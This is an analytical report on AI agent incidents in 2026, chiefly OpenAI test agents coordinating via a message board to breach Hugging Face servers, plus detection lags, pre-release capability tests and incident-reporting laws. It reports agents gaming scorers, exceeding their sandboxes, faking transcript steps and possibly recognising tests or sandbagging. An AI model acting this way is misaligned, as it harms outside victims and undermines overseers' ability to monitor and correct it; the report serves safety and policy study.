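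The Hugging Face attack surfaced fastest by far and did the most damage. It was severe enough for the victim to investigate and publish what it found. The false tip and the visa forms hurt nobody, so nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to look into them. This is a problem for early warning, because a precursor is most useful while it is still harmless, which is when it is likely to take longest to surface.

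The lags also distort any chart of incidents over time. Most of the events in the table happened between April and July, but most of the disclosures came in September and October. A chart of disclosures would show a surge in autumn, which a reader might blame on the newest models. The absence of later events from the table is weak evidence that agents had started to behave better, because with a typical lag of three and a half months, most incidents from August would not be disclosed until late November or December.

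### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest record comes from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation it invited, both published on 26 August. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was an internal-only research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

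Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that could not solve its task honestly tended to look for a way to cheat.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. That evening one of them started leaving notes where others could read them, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

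OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers to all their tasks, though they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

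Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused a user's account at another company and an application belonging to a customer of a cloud service.

#### Three earlier signs

OpenAI had several chances to anticipate the attack. By 26 May, 46 days before it began, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw an agent doing so and using a message board. On 27 June, 14 days before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

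On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had given themselves administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

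Three of the four conditions for a working warning were met. There were signs of danger, staff saw them, and 46 days would have been plenty of time to stop a test. The fourth condition, recognition, failed because staff treated each sign as a local fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. As at Davis-Besse, people investigated an early event but the lesson didn't reach those who needed it, though this time both groups worked for the same company.

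When OpenAI went back over one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task. The rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed that rise.

Unlike a sticking valve, these precursors helped to cause what came later. Training rewards whatever gets the task done, so agents that succeeded by misusing a system became more likely to try it again. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. A precursor that nobody catches during training can raise the chance of the next one, so slow detection does more harm than it would in a power station.

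#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

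On 19 July a security tool separately alerted OpenAI that agents were breaking into its own internal systems. While investigating, staff found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI found out partly by luck. The alert that prompted it to investigate came six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended and concerned a separate break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look. But OpenAI says the name of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so Hugging Face might well have traced the attack itself, though probably later.

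OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigation did not cover the new monitoring.

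#### What the outside investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They think they saw just over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the official scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own response. The investigators therefore could not check why staff had not acted on the earlier signs, which is the most important question for early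 warning, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

The investigators also could not be sure that the records were intact. Many agents wanted to alter their own transcripts, and agents had successfully faked steps in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. The investigators think it unlikely that any agent edited it.

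The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

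OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A reader who commented on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a crash. Wijk and colleagues concede that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by the report's conclusions. Even with these limits, their report gives far more detail about an AI incident than a database entry based on news articles could.

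### Would wider adoption have made these incidents more likely?

Counting customers would not have helped to track the danger in most of these incidents. The agents that attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face were in training or tests, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) reports that the cases Anthropic disclosed in October arose in testing and in employees' use of its models.

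The agents had to be able to find unreported weaknesses to attack Hugging Face. Once agents had this ability, the danger grew with internal use, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The right measure of exposure is therefore the number and length of runs inside the company, which only the developer knows.

Releasing such a model would change the risk per run as well as the number of runs. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. If customers then ran 100 times as many comparable tasks, the total risk would be about the same as before the release.

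The break-ins at the Australian portal and at the three organisations in the Anthropic case followed the same pattern as the one at Hugging Face. For the Anthropic and Meta agents whose test environments were misconfigured, the risk also depended on how many tests used the faulty setup.

The false murder tip and the visa applications are closer to ordinary harms that grow with adoption. Filling in a form takes little skill, and the false tip came from one of Anthropic's cheaper models. If millions of people let agents fill in forms for them, police forces and consulates can expect many more invented tips and mistaken applications. The agents on the German wiki also needed little more skill than a human vandal, but they were there to cheat at tasks a developer had given them, so more training would have increased the risk more directly than more customers would.

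The UK AI Security Institute's tests are the only case in the table for which the total number of runs is known. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Allowing for chance, the true rate in those conditions was probably between 4% and 14%. Nobody has published how many runs passed without trouble for RubyGems or the visa applications, so no such rate can be calculated for them.

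### What the known cases leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the incidents in the table. Their agents may misbehave more than other developers' agents, or the two companies may have looked harder or attracted more attention. Anthropic found most of its cases by reading its own transcripts. A developer that never read its transcripts would have fewer publicly known incidents, regardless of how its agents behaved.

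METR's wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against what the user wanted. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. The incidents come from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the list includes only incidents that somebody documented.

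Outsiders can also detect attacks on some victims more easily than on others. Anyone can inspect packages on RubyGems or edits to a public wiki, and researchers used these traces to expose both cases. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research lab, similarly spotted a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents probably linked to OpenAI. An attack on a private company's internal network would leave no public traces. Some victims also prefer to stay anonymous. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* explains that Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request.

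Disclosing an incident can hurt a company. A non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for a false tip that they might never have connected with AI if the company had not told them. Other developers can see that a company that searches its records and publishes the results may look worse than one that does neither.

Developers also overlook whole areas of their own work. Anthropic discovered that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its first risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the platforms the contractors used for these chats. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely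 that it has similar problems it does not know about.

There is a way to estimate how many incidents remain hidden. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and the same method works when two groups search for incidents separately. Suppose a developer finds 12 incidents in its logs, outside researchers find 8 from public traces, and 3 are on both lists. The developer found 3 of the researchers' 8, so its search seems to catch about three in eight. The total would then be

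12 × 8 / 3 = 32

The two lists together contain 17 incidents, so about 15 would still be unknown. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Nobody can yet do this calculation for real incidents, because it requires developers to publish complete lists. Anthropic's October report did not include the number of cases the company had found, according to Sky TG24.

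### Did the warnings come in time?

One reason for optimism is that the warnings came before any catastrophe. Agents broke their limits many times while the consequences were still small, as the argument from minor roles predicts, although this happened in laboratories rather than in junior jobs. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission also prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found cases going back months. A developer that searched its existing records every week could find such cases within days instead of months.

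Pessimists reply that the outcome depended on the agents' goals, which happened to be getting test scores and council documents. The skills that gave them control of Hugging Face's servers would have worked just as well for destroying data or spreading further. If a future agent has a more harmful goal, the first incident of this size may itself be the disaster.

The agents were also easy to catch. At RubyGems, one of them labelled its own code as malicious. OpenAI found that agents often tried to deceive the automated scorer but seldom tried to hide from human reviewers. An agent that did hide from people would be much harder to detect, and finding it would probably take longer than the lags in the table suggest. The faked transcript steps show that some agents could already tamper with part of the evidence.

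Both sides are partly right, because they mean different kinds of warning. The incidents gave developers good reason to expect worse incidents from later models, and a lag of a few months in that kind of warning is bad but perhaps tolerable. But there was almost no chance to interrupt an attack in progress. The agents went from one server to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI learned what they had done nine days after the attack began.

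## Comparing the record of use with tests made before release

A developer can run a capability test before a model has any users, so the result doesn't depend on anyone being harmed or on a victim noticing. In principle, such tests could warn of a threshold-triggered risk before any event in use does. For hacking, there are now enough dated test results and intrusions to check whether the tests gave warning first.

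Testers give a model a set of tasks, run it several times on each and record how often it succeeds. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also assessed how long each hacking task would take a human expert, timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using estimates for the rest. From these times and the success rates, AISI calculated a "time horizon", here the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

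A time horizon of 16 minutes can guide action only if a developer has decided in advance how much ability is dangerous.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, sets two thresholds for hacking, "High" and "Critical". A model at High could help with anything from complex intrusions to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that defenders don't yet know about, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

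OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the rating as a precaution. In early August it said it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

In this case the threshold mostly led to safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 36% of the time. OpenAI also describes monitoring the model's full written reasoning and running an evaluation of its behaviour that can block internal use.

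### AISI's results in order

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

Even the faster estimate soon looked too slow. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at its six longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, but these caveats are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

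AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results don't establish a ranking.

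Models can seem to gain the ability to finish an attack suddenly, partly because attacks can have many steps. If a model succeeded at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, and one failure ended the attack, it would finish about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. The number of steps completed is therefore an earlier sign of progress than the number of attacks finished, and Opus 4.6 already got halfway on average.

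AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

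The range was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Still, Sol had the same advantages and failed, so the gap between the models is probably real. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a similar gap on current commercial products with no planted flaws, where Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and Sol solved 14%.

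### Did the test results come before the intrusions?

The table compares three early test-based warnings with four intrusions. The warnings are AISI's first doubling estimate (published 18 December 2025), OpenAI's first High rating (5 February 2026), and the first completion of The Last Ones. AISI reported that completion in April, on or after the 7th, so the table gives a range for it.

| Intrusion | Days after the doubling estimate | Days after the High rating | Days after the range completion |
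|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, detected mid-September 2025 | About 94 days before | About 143 days before | 204–227 days before |
| First break-in during Anthropic's tests, April 2026 | 104–133 | 55–84 | Same month |
| RubyGems, from 5 May 2026 | 138 | 89 | 5–28 |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 205 | 156 | 72–95 |

The espionage campaign came before all three warnings. This is partly because AISI tests models working alone with simple software around them, whereas the spies had built their own framework and stepped in at important moments. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk for this reason. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest, but the espionage case supports the argument.

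AISI did have earlier evidence. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and one did later that year. But AISI didn't report this until December, three months after Anthropic had detected the spies. Similarly, AISI made its faster doubling estimate internally in February 2026 but didn't publish it until 14 May, two days after the main attack on RubyGems. Test results can also have a detection lag if the people who need them don't see them.

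Tests made before release gave between zero and about seven months' warning of the break-ins by AI agents, depending on the test. The seven-month figure makes the tests look more useful than they were, because it comes from a doubling time, which is a very general warning. The completion of the test range The Last Ones was a more specific warning, and it came about two and a half to three months before the Hugging Face attack. But in that range, the model starts inside a weakly defended network.

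Zero Energy seems closer to what happened at Hugging Face, where agents had to find flaws nobody had planted. AISI reported the first success on Zero Energy nearly five months after that attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet it took part in the attack. Another model carried out most of the attack, so the cases are not directly comparable, but they show that a model's failure on a hard range is weak evidence that its agents can't break into a real company.

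The results may give more useful warning about open-weight models, which nobody can monitor. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's ability would appear between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this ability to reach open models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Companies can patch or disconnect old systems before then.

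### Ability without instructions

AISI's range results showed what models could do when told to attack. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI says it "explicitly directed" the model to attack and gave it network access to do so. The agents that broke into RubyGems and Hugging Face had not been told to attack.

On this point the tests were falsely reassuring. None of the models in AISI's December 2025 report had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI did call for people to keep tracking the early signs of autonomy it had seen. In March 2026 it also released a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run them, but that test too measured agents' ability to escape rather than their tendency to do so.

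AISI published a simulation of uninstructed attacks in September, after its own test agents had misbehaved in July. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and that Sol did so in 6.3%. Real incidents of uninstructed behaviour therefore came before this simulation, though it may still give warning about later models.

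### Biology, where no event has tested the tests

Tests have shown warning signs in biology for some time. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Models have since far surpassed the human score in biology and are catching up in chemistry. AISI cautions that knowledge alone isn't equivalent to the support an experienced researcher can give in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and work out why an experiment failed. It has seen considerable progress on those tasks too.

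No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so we can't calculate how far in advance any warning came. The absence of attacks could mean that one is still coming, or that people are held back by something other than a lack of knowledge, such as a lack of skill with laboratory equipment.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on recreating a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

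Nine successes are too few to show that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, which is weak evidence of a modest benefit.

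The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had enabled even a third of novices to finish, about 26 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. However, it is weak evidence about newer models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of models from 2026. Recruiting novices and giving them weeks in a laboratory takes much longer than releasing a model, so by the time results are available, the developer will usually have replaced the model tested.

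### Ways a test can mislead

A model may recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an agent running inside a sandbox, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. An agent that can do this could behave well only during tests, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. If an agent would attack outside targets in 5% of real runs, but recognises four out of five simulations and never attacks in those, testers would measure a rate of 1%.

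Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can get a score that overstates its ability.

A test also stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't show whether a model that passes everything could manage a task that takes 20 or 200 hours. The 2.5-million-token budget keeps scores low enough to compare, but it understates what a model could do with more. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the ranges and thinks performance would still improve with more. Harder tests take time to build. Zero Energy took five months, slightly longer than AISI's estimated doubling time, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

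The third problem is that developers mostly grade their own models. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran tests against it and decided whether Astra qualified. It has commercial reasons to rate a model too low, because a higher rating brings delays and restrictions, but a high rating can also be good publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests.

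Outside testing helps with both suspicions. AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). But those results came three months after OpenAI rated the first model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its mid-November release, and published the result on 1 December. AISI's agreement with a high rating also doesn't show that an outside tester would have caught a rating that was too low.

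### Using tests and incidents together

In the precursor model, tests can help estimate q, the escalation probability, and incident records can help estimate r, the rate of precursors. Suppose that agents break out of their test environments 20 times a year, and that taking over a company's network from there requires five more steps. If tests show that the current model completes each step half the time, q is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and a takeover would happen about once every 19 months. If the next model completes each step 80% of the time, q rises to about 33% and the average wait falls to about eight weeks. Analysts could calculate this increase from the test results before release, even if the number of breakouts stayed the same.

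The estimate would be rough. Testing on a range without defenders makes q look too high, and testing with simple software around the model makes it look too low. The steps also aren't independent, since a model that is good at one is usually good at the others. Even so, a rough estimate for the new model would be more useful than a precise one for its predecessor.

Unlike tests before release, incident reports and usage monitoring can show how many people want to misuse a model and how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary work, but both are patchy. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It recommends quick responses to frequent harms, and tests with thresholds set in advance for harms that would be hard to reverse.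 This approach uses incident data and tests where each works best, but a threshold for hacking also needs incident data, because the danger depends on how often agents try to hack as well as on how good they are at it.

Testing can itself add to r, since several of the 2026 incidents began in cybersecurity tests. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This makes the test less realistic, but it also prevents a model that leaves its assigned task from attacking an outside company.

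## Deciding what developers must report

The evidence for most of the 2026 precursors was in transcripts and logs that only the developers could read. A government that wants to learn of such events before they do serious damage has to get developers to report them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting requires a definition of a qualifying event, and current laws differ most in how they define it.

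No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills on incident reporting and on the oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The binding rules that matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore come from the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois.

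### Whether someone has to be hurt first

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
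3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The first three categories are of little use for early warning. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was injured.

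Only the fourth category could then cover an event like the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each of its conditions shortly after the attack became public. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve their tasks. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception of the developer or an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

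Evidence published in August strengthened the case for reporting. Outside investigators found that agents had faked steps in some of the transcripts, which looks much like deception. The agents had also taken control of several groups of machines, which seems clearly relevant to catastrophic risk. California officials nevertheless said the attack fell below the state's threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the fourth category is that it requires a report only if the developer can already tell that the model was deceptive and that the risk has risen. Establishing either often takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

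#### The European definition

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar. A "serious incident" is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, even if the model caused it only indirectly. The European Commission's draft guidelines from September 2025 give the example of a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

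This definition still requires harm. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show they comply with the Act, goes somewhat further by setting a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. OpenAI has signed the Code.

The Hugging Face attack easily fits the Code's wording. Under the Act alone, a duty to report it would depend on arguing that the attack caused serious harm to property. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI, but this doesn't settle whether it had to.

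RubyGems is a more doubtful case. The EU rules probably didn't require a report, although someone could argue that 2,000 malicious packages are a serious breach in themselves. The library stopped accepting new accounts for four days, but that disruption was reversible. The agents also tried to steal users' keys and apparently failed. If they had succeeded, an attacker could have tampered with software that many companies depend on. The attempt was a near miss, and neither the Act nor the Code requires companies to report a near miss on its own. The Code calls for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident that has already happened.

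#### Wider triggers

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report any event likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These events would include loss of control and deception, but also unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures.

The burden of a trigger this broad also depends on what the report must contain. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many events if each report needs only a few lines, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for demanding disclosures. The state laws have a very narrow trigger even though they require only a very short report.

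In the precursor model, requiring developers to report only incidents that cause harm does not improve the detection of harmless precursors, so it does not help produce a warning before the catastrophe.

### Which models, and at what stage

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than a tenth of that amount poses systemic risk, which brings it under the reporting duty in Article 55 of the Act. The Commission can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law.

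California's threshold may leave out cases like the false murder tip, since one of Anthropic's cheaper models was behind it.

The stage of development matters more for the 2026 cases, because the agents that attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face were in training or testing. California's law handles this better than its definition of an incident suggests, because it covers internal use and requires reports to state whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

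In the EU the answer is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and under the Code, companies should manage risks throughout that lifecycle. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when it took part in the Hugging Face attack, but the model that did most of the damage had never been released. OpenAI and the Commission could therefore each make a reasonable case about whether the attack had to be reported. The case for a duty to report is weaker still for the RubyGems agents, because they were in a training run.

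Arnold and Llerena expect this question to become more important. Developers are usually the first to use their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If those models also speed up the developers' research, the gap between what a company has and what the public can see may widen.

Two other articles of the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform for as long as they are in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These duties should be useful for harms that scale with adoption. However, the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

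### How fast

The table gives the deadline for the first report. Illinois shares the trigger of the other two states.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (the same models) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
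| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
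| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance | Control incident or control near-miss | Voluntary, no deadline |

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If all three rules had been in force and had applied, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have sped up the first notice.

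The deadlines would not have helped much in the slower cases either, because they start only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, under the EU Code, or discovers the incident, in California. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and nine more to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total from 81 days to 75, and a 15-day deadline would have changed nothing. If OpenAI first learned of its part in the RubyGems attack on 11 September, a report under the Code's five-day limit could have arrived as late as 16 September, 128 days after the main attack began.

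Lawmakers who want earlier warning would therefore gain more by making companies search their records than by shortening the deadline by a few days. Very short deadlines can also slow the response to an incident, because the people who must write the report may be the ones trying to stop the agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest that in such cases companies send a brief notice first and the details later. The EU Code already works roughly this way. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

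### How much detail

California requires a report to include the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. A company could meet these requirements for the Hugging Face attack in half a page.

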